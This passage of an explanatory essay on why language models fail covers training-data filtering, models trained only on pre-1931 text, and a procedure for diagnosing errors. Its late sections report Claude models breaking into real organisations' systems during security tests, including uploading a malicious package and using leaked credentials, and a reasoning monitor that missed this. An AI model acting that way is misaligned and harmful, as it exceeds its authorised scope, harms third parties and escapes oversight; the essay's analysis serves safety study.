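The filtered models still answered these questions, often with medical words in the wrong places. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. This looks more like a missing concept than a missing fact, because someone who has forgotten what causes bone cysts still knows that a cyst isn't a living thing. Some of these errors may come from the models' small size.

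The results also depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier can still work if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful, but the model then loses more of its other abilities.

### Refusing an unfamiliar subject

Some researchers worry that a model must know a subject to handle it safely. A model can't decline a dangerous request unless it recognises the request as dangerous, and that might take knowledge that filtering removed. Earlier studies supported this worry, finding that models that had seen less offensive language in training were harder to teach to identify it or respond to it properly.

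Rathi and Radford examined this concern in their largest models. They trained each one to refuse health questions and answer general requests normally, then tested it on new examples of both.

| Filtering method | New health questions | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model did | no notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model did | no notable increase in refusals |
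| Document filtering | refused only slightly more often than general requests | refused almost as often as health questions |

Their explanation is that to refuse medical questions, a model only has to distinguish words it has learned to use from words it hasn't. With token removal, the model's training data contained almost no medical terms, so all of medicine is unfamiliar to it, and it can learn to refuse anything unfamiliar. Offensive text mostly combines ordinary words in offensive ways, so it doesn't stand out in the same way. The image networks that Dietterich and Guyer studied also seemed to detect new objects by the absence of familiar features.

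In a further test that fits this explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers for the larger models could tell medical from non-medical words almost as well after filtering as before, but they did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

So a model doesn't have to know a subject to refuse questions about it. But developers often want a model to answer most questions on a subject and refuse a few. In medicine, the model would have to tell harmless questions from harmful ones, and the filtered models were poor at distinguishing even two branches of medicine. If a model refuses questions because they are unfamiliar, it may also refuse questions about other subjects that were rare in its training text. The general requests in this test probably wouldn't reveal that, since most such requests concern everyday matters.

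### Missing facts and intact reading

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out a narrow part of biology with possible harmful uses and left general biology in. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of key terms to flag suspect documents. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total, while the other used a classifier to review some of them first. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of tokens, so differences between them should come from the content of the training data, not the amount.

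The standard test for this loss consists of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%, so most of its score could in principle have come from such tricks. They therefore made two stricter versions of the test. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rates each answer without seeing the rest. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and no better than chance on the second. They had no apparent loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

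The researchers also wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. They asked each question both without the abstract (closed-book) and with it (open-book). The filtered models failed the closed-book questions but did well on the open-book ones, so they lacked the facts but could still use them when given the abstract.

Open-book success alone doesn't prove that the facts were absent, because a model that has stored a fact but can't recall it would also do better when given the answer. The stronger evidence is that the filtered models relearned the subject slowly, even when further training included about 300 million tokens of text about it. If the facts had been in the parameters, they should have come back quickly. Suppressing a subject after a model has learned it tends to hide the knowledge without erasing it.

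The open-book test also sets a low bar for competence. O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could pass using only a careful reading of it. Questions that require combining several unfamiliar ideas would better test whether a model can reason about the subject. The filtered models were also trained on plenty of ordinary biology, so most of the words in the abstracts would have been familiar. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had learned almost no medical vocabulary, so a medical abstract might help them much less, but nobody gave them an open-book test.

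O'Brien and colleagues also tried to give the models false beliefs instead of leaving them with none. They had another model rewrite scientific papers to make their statements false, then mixed these papers into the training text. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text teaches a model enough of a subject's vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice questions. In Peels's terms, it was easier to leave a model in deep ignorance than in disbelieving ignorance.

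Filtering training data doesn't control what a model reads later. A company that runs its own model could benefit from this by letting only trusted users connect the model to a library on the filtered subject. If anyone can give the model text on that subject, filtering needs to be combined with other safeguards.

Commercial models are far larger than the ones in either study. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on larger models, but they caution that the trend may reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

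### Working out what the filter removed

Radford and others at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents. Some contained a French phrase or two, such as a quoted saying, and that was enough for people to get basic French out of the model. A filter that judges whole documents would keep an English article with one French sentence in it, and this was part of the reason for filtering tokens.

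GPT-2 saw at least a few examples of French, but a model can also fill a gap when its training data never states the fact directly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code. No training text stated which city the code stood for, but the model could say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions about the city, without writing out any reasoning first.

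Distances to known cities can be enough to identify an unnamed one. Each distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around a known city, so two distances leave only the two points where the circles cross. A third distance usually determines which point is correct. If the unnamed city is Paris, a filter that searches the training text for "Paris" would find nothing to remove, but the text would still contain enough information to identify the city.

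Rathi and Radford cite this kind of inference as a possible weakness of loss masking, because the model still reads the medical words and may learn something about their meaning from the surrounding sentences. Token removal prevents this by hiding the words, but it also leaves gaps in the sentences. In their results, token removal slowed medical learning more than loss masking did, which suggests that the difference matters.

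The Paris experiment is also a limited guide to what filters will miss. The model's training data before fine-tuning had included a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to connect the code to information it already had. A model trained on nothing about Paris could at best have worked out the unnamed city's location. Treutlein and colleagues also found this kind of inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

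System C, by contrast, could not infer its missing row. Facts about the world fall between these two cases. Someone's birthday is nearly independent of everything else, whereas a well-connected fact, such as the capital of a large country, leaves traces in thousands of documents about other things. A filter is therefore more likely to keep a model from learning the birthday, provided it catches every mention.

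### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

One simple way to filter training data is to leave out everything written after a certain year. Historians and economists want models trained this way for studying the past, and AI researchers want to know how well such models can deal with things they can't have read about.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because US copyright has expired on earlier works. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model they trained on text from 1700 to 1913.

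To check that the filter worked, both groups measured how well the models predicted short descriptions of historical events. They used the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a description, which is higher when the model gives the description a lower probability. This number rose for events after each model's cutoff, but not for a modern model that had presumably been trained on text about all the events.

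Removing text written after a cutoff date also removes some information about earlier events, because people often write about events years later. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840. Its surprise at accounts of past events rises gradually, starting before that year. Most of its material on the period comes from court chronicles, which stop in 1820 because officials compiled the next set only in 1856. The filter removed that later set, and with it much of the model's information about the 1820s and 1830s.

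Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models could say what an event was and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base version | 1930 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
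| talkie, trained for conversation | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 1913 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM, best trained version | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Even the best of these models could not identify most of the events before its cutoff. Training for conversation raised talkie's score about twelvefold, which suggests that the base version had learned about many of the events but couldn't recall them when asked in this form. Talkie's developers used modern Claude models to grade it and talk to it during that training, which may have introduced a little modern knowledge, although the test found hardly any.

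The low scores also make this a weak test for leaks. A model that recalls 6% of the events it could have read about will probably miss most of any later events that slipped into its training text. The table's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogue dates. A catalogue may list a journal under the year its first volume appeared, so the filter let through later volumes of journals founded before 1913.

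Later information also leaked into Talkie. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and that the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although they call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction". Old books can contain newer introductions and footnotes, and a classifier meant to catch anachronisms missed some.

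### What the historical models can do

Ignorance of modern facts explains only part of talkie's low scores on modern tests. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on the modern web, with the same design and the same amount of computing power as talkie. It did better on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered closed only about half of the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

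Bad transcription may explain part of the rest. All of talkie's training text came from printed pages, and programs that turn scans into text make many mistakes. A model trained on the uncorrected output of standard programs learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

The style of the questions also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, kept only timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote the scenes in older prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Qwen3-4B presumably still had the relevant knowledge, but the unfamiliar wording made it harder to use.

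Talkie's predictions mostly extend the past. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026) reports that Talkie described the Europe of 2026 as having a billion inhabitants and steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 crossed the Atlantic in about half that time, so the answer seems to draw more on older books in the training text than on the state of the world in 1930. Talkie said a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it named tensions between China and Japan and between Italy and Yugoslavia as dangers. Many people in 1930 would have said much the same, and a single conversation is weak evidence of how well a model forecasts.

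The programming test is more informative, because text from before 1931 contains no computer programs. Levine and colleagues showed models of different sizes a few Python programs and asked them to write new ones, giving them 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though the number rose slowly with model size. Every correct solution from the historical models was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

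In one of them, talkie received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Ciphers and subtraction were both familiar before 1931, so the model would have had the idea of undoing a shift and needed only the notation, which the example supplied. As with the open-book questions, information in the context let the model use an ability it already had.

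### Deriving general relativity from what was known in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

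The cutoff is necessary because a modern model's training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem with a 20-billion-parameter language model that had to choose which of two rival theories was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. Three pairs came from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory, and the researchers constructed two more. With the usual names in place, the model chose correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers renamed every quantity, it scored 48%, and guessing would give 50%.

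Relativity was the exception, which the model got right every time even after the renaming because the formula itself is famous enough to recognise. Without relativity, the score after renaming falls to 35%. However, the names also helped with the two constructed cases, where renaming reduced accuracy from 83% to 25%. If the researchers invented these cases, the model can't have remembered them, so part of what it lost may have been the meaning of the quantities rather than a memory of the history.

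A few people have begun trying the historical version. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points to Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla's project using the model GPT-1900. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla made another using only earlier text. It has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained further on old physics texts. In the table above, GPT-1900 identified only about one in 18 events from before its cutoff. Models at this level, or at the level of talkie's one-line programs, are nowhere near deriving general relativity.

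Some writers doubt that more text or computing power would be enough. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that some discoveries can't come from reasoning within an existing theory. Max Planck, for example, had to propose a physical possibility that classical physics did not contain. The paper also discusses Zahavy's related argument that language models use the words of physics without the bodily experience that gives those words meaning. On this view, a model from 1911 would fail because it lacked a concept, and more text from before 1911 would not supply it.

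General relativity is a less clear example than Planck's discovery. By 1911 physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions. Einstein had also published the idea that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. A system trained only on data up to 1911 would therefore have many of the pieces, but it is unclear whether it could join them by forming the concept of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Networks do sometimes form a useful representation without new data, as the small transformers that learned clock arithmetic did. But those networks trained on many examples of a fixed task, with a clear signal for every wrong answer, and theoretical physics provides nothing comparable.

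Success would be convincing only if no account of the theory had leaked into the training text. One physics journal misdated in a library catalogue could spoil the test, and leaks become harder to exclude as the collection grows. Failure would also be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might fail because it was trained on too little text or on badly transcribed pages, even if a larger system of the same kind could succeed.

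*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. The designers know that such a world has a simple law to find, and no book contains the answer. The paper argues that if systems could find those laws, or rediscover old theories from old text, but still made no comparable advances in real physics, the obstacle might partly be physics itself. The undiscovered theories may be too complex, or too hard to test by experiment.

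## How to tell the kinds of failure apart, and why it matters

A model trained on old text could fail to derive general relativity for several reasons, and a wrong answer from an ordinary chatbot is just as ambiguous. A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Five things to change

For a language model, five changes are worth trying, roughly in order of cost:

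1. Supply the missing fact, by putting the value or statement that the answer depends on into the context.
2. Rephrase the question, for example by reversing it or splitting it into smaller ones.
3. Allow more reasoning, by letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.
4. Add a few examples of similar questions with their correct answers.
5. Train the model further, then test it on cases that the new training left out.

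Each of the first four changes should start from the original question in a new conversation. Otherwise the fact supplied at step 1 stays in the context, and a success at step 2 may come from that fact rather than the new wording.

The tester also needs to ask the original question several times before changing anything, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If the tester tries each of the first four steps once and none has any effect, the chance that at least one will appear to work is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If the tester tries each step ten times, a useless step will produce nine or more right answers less than 0.2% of the time.

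The table shows what to expect if the error has a single cause.

| Step | Missing input | Missing example | Missing concept | Failed access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the fact | repairs the answer | repairs this answer only | changes little | repairs the answer |
| Rephrase the question | no effect | no effect | no effect, or a different wrong answer | often repairs the answer |
| Allow more reasoning | no effect | no effect | helps only if a long calculation can replace the concept | often repairs the answer |
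| Add a few examples | no effect | helps if they include the missing kind of case | changes little | sometimes helps |
| Train further | no effect unless the system also starts to receive the value | repairs the cases that the training covers | needs many varied examples, or a different design | may also bring back facts that the training left out |

Supplying the fact repairs every kind of error except a missing concept, so success at step 1 doesn't show much about whether the model had stored the fact. Steps 2 and 3 test this because they add no outside information. A missing input and a missing example give nearly the same results in the first three rows. To tell them apart, the tester has to ask whether training could ever have supplied the value. Training text could include a drug's maximum dose, but not a particular patient's weight this morning.

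### Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is a good error to try the table on because most of the evidence already exists.

Models can easily reverse the fact if the context states who Tom Cruise's mother is, so GPT-4 doesn't lack the concept of a mother or a son. Asking the question the other way round gets the right answer, so the model has stored the fact in at least one direction. But someone who doesn't already know the answer can't use that rephrasing, because it contains the name they want. Reasoning before answering also removed most of GPT-5's trouble with reversed questions. These results are all consistent with failed access.

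Step 5 suggests a different diagnosis. Training on other facts in both orders didn't help, but training on the same facts in reversed order did, which is what the table predicts for a missing example. The two diagnoses are compatible if a model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries. The table doesn't show how the fact is stored, but a developer can still learn from it that adding reversed text or a search engine would help more than training on more facts about other celebrities.

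### Where the procedure goes wrong

A passage that supplies a fact may also teach the concept. Suppose a hospital chatbot has to calculate a child's dose of an invented drug, and the rule is 15 mg per kilogram, up to 500 mg. For a 40 kg child, the chatbot answers 600 mg. The tester adds a page from the drug's leaflet, and the chatbot answers 500 mg. It may have lacked only the number 500, or it may also have lacked the concept that a dose calculated by weight can have a maximum, which the leaflet explains. Adding only the words "maximum dose 500 mg" would be a better test. The same doubt applies to the filtered biology models that did well when given a paper's abstract, since an abstract may explain a term as well as report a result.

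A failure can also have several causes. If the chatbot has neither the child's weight nor the maximum dose, supplying only the weight produces 600 mg, and supplying only the maximum leaves the chatbot guessing at the weight. A tester who tries one change at a time might wrongly conclude that the chatbot lacks a concept, when it would answer correctly if given both values. Including or omitting each of the first four steps gives 16 combinations. Trying each one ten times takes 160 answers, which is easy for one important question but a lot of work for a thousand.

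A system may also withhold an ability it has. Every step short of further training can then fail, so the system appears to lack the concept.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long worried about reading too much into a single failure. Most English speakers stumble over the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped." With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. They know the grammar, but they run out of short-term memory. Noam Chomsky used the term "competence" for what speakers know about their language and "performance" for how they use it on a given occasion.

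Developmental psychologists make the same distinction when a child fails a task because the instructions confused her. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may fail a test because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a person may fail because a picture was shown too briefly. A fair comparison has to allow for such limits in both.

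Linguists use "competence" more narrowly than the account of the four systems did. They would more likely call System D's failure one of performance, since D could recite the whole table. In either sense, one wrong answer doesn't show that a system is unable to do something. A tester can show an ability with a few successes that luck can't explain, but to show an inability, they would have to rule out every wording, amount of reasoning and set of examples, and nobody can try them all. The five steps cover the most promising ones.

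Critics have also used the distinction against language models, arguing that the models copy patterns of usage (performance) without the knowledge behind them. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) calls this dismissal premature. He points out that researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene in its internal workings, which they mostly can't do with people.

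Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turned that idea into a measurement. In "orangutans, a genus of apes, are primates", a competent system should change the verb when the subject changes between singular and plural, and ignore the phrase between the commas. To test this, the researchers train a small classifier to detect a property in the model's internal activity, then alter the activity until the classifier detects a different value. The model's competence is how closely the resulting changes in its answers match the correct rule, on a scale from 0 to 1.

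The method can expose a model that gets the right answers from irrelevant clues, which a test of answers alone would miss unless it happened to include a case where the clues mislead. Using it requires having access to the model's internals and knowing the correct rule in advance. Davies and colleagues tried it on two small, older models and 14 tasks about word relations, such as what kind of thing a laser is. It remains much easier to apply to verbs than to a question about medicine.

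### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Much of the gap between the best models and people on simple tasks now comes from unreliable performance. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group began with a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

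The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a lenient measure, which requires only one right answer from several tries at a group of related questions, and all five scored 100% on it. On their strict measure, which requires the model to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%. Random errors alone can produce a drop of that size, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

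The two measures differ widely for weaker models. Across 12 representative models, the lenient score was never below 98.5%, while the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The model with the lowest strict score can solve at least one variant in almost every group, but it isn't reliable. The lenient score overstates its ability, since a lucky guess at the number of mugs counts as a success, and solving one variant doesn't show that the model can solve the other three. Even so, most of these errors look like lapses in using an ability, not a complete lack of that ability.

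### Why more reasoning doesn't help a model see

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, but that share depends partly on how many questions include a picture. Letting models reason for longer improved their answers much less on visual questions than on text and symbols, which is more informative about the cause.

The table suggests why. With a text question, all the words are in the context, so a model that makes a mistake can often correct it by working more carefully. With a picture, the model first converts the image into internal activity and then reasons from that. If the conversion loses the colour of the third letter, by the data processing inequality no reasoning about what remains can restore it. The reasoning part of the model is then like System A, which never received its second bit. The model as a whole is more like System B, because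 it received the picture but could not adequately represent part of it.

Two changes would test this for the neon sign. The tester could describe the sign in words, listing each letter with its colour. If the model then answers correctly, it can pick out third letters but has trouble seeing them. The tester could also enlarge each word and show the words one at a time. If that works, the model has the concepts of letters and colours and probably loses fine detail when it takes in the whole sign. If neither change works, the cause is probably not vision.

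*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures, tries to rule out other causes of error by removing ambiguous questions, checking the answers, and excluding questions that a model could answer from the text or from general knowledge. Models still showed consistent weaknesses on tasks that ordinary people do reliably, which supports the view that many visual errors come from perception and not from misunderstanding the question. However, reasoning did bring small gains on visual questions, so some of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* may be lapses of the kind that also affect text.

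### Models told that the internet wasn't there

The cause of a failure matters most when a system can do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret text from a target machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

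In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

One possible explanation is that the model had false information. It believed the prompt, treated the internet as part of the exercise, and would have behaved properly if it had known the truth. The other is that it had enough evidence that the systems were real and failed to use it. Anthropic initially leaned towards the first explanation, but in a longer assessment in September, which covered a fourth incident, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing that everything was simulated.

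There is a reasonable case for the first reading. The people running the test made the false statement. Security exercises are supposed to look realistic, so a realistic detail is only weak evidence that something is real. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. When the researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and told the model explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, it stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in every replay. In 22% of the replays, though, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

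The evidence for the second reading comes from further experiments on the same incident:

- Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each result the model had received, one at a time and without the history. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.
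- At the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%.
- A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context. With one further turn by the model after the reminder, the figure was 55%, and with three it was 40%.

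The contrast between 79% and 1% exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the separate copies directly whether each result was real, while nobody asked the model during the incident. A good simulation would also produce results that look real in isolation. The replays at the point of commitment are harder to explain by false information, because the model acted as before even when its written reasoning included the possibility that the target was real. The fading reminder resembles failed access, since the instruction was still in the context but lost its effect within a few turns. The model also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and Pritchard's account of ignorance requires this kind of failure of inquiry.

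In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It went ahead much less often when there were clues that the attack was unauthorised, so its mistaken assumption explains much of its behaviour, even though it hardly ever questioned that assumption. Anthropic also found recklessness in these incidents, meaning a willingness to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. To the extent that a model knows harm is possible and carries on, neither missing information nor an inability to use it explains its behaviour.

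Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the cause was false information, developers need to make the information true by disconnecting test machines from the internet, checking that they are really disconnected, and listing the systems the model may attack. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. If the cause was a failure to use evidence, better information will help only when it is unmistakable and recent. Developers then have to train the model to weigh evidence differently and have something outside the model to stop it when it weighs evidence badly.

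Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both a security failure and the models' behaviour. This is sensible, because a remedy for either could fail. More training aimed at the models' conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of its task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the 30% is hard to interpret. Monitoring can also fail. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor too that nothing was real.

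### How long "it can't" remains true

Developers also rely on inability as a reason to consider a model safe. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argued that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or to the models' training, and did not think the report could rule out misalignment with confidence. Their review was relatively brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

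An assurance based on a model's inability lasts only as long as the inability does, which depends on the cause. If the model lacks an input, such as a password, the limit holds until somebody supplies the input or the model finds it. Mythos 5, for example, reached the internet with credentials it found in its test environment. If the model lacks an example, the limit may last only until it runs a search.

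Failed access is a worse basis for an assurance because the model needs no new information to succeed. Another user may find a wording that works, or a developer may allow more reasoning. Testers who saw a failure after trying a single prompt can't tell whether it was a failure of access.

A missing concept gives better protection against users, since documents and clever prompts do little to supply it. It protects less well against the developer's next round of training. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic, for example, eventually found the rule with no new data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

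Any such limit also holds for less time as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), another METR study from that month found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tests roughly twice as fast as in previous years, although the company had redacted the most important evidence. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

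A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore use something like the lenient measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, because an attacker may need a model to succeed only once, whereas a hospital needs its chatbot to be right every time. If a model fails a dangerous task 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a rate of 5%, a person who tried 100 times would have a 99% chance of at least one success. If all 50 attempts used the same wording with no extra reasoning, the result wouldn't show how high the success rate could be with a different prompt.
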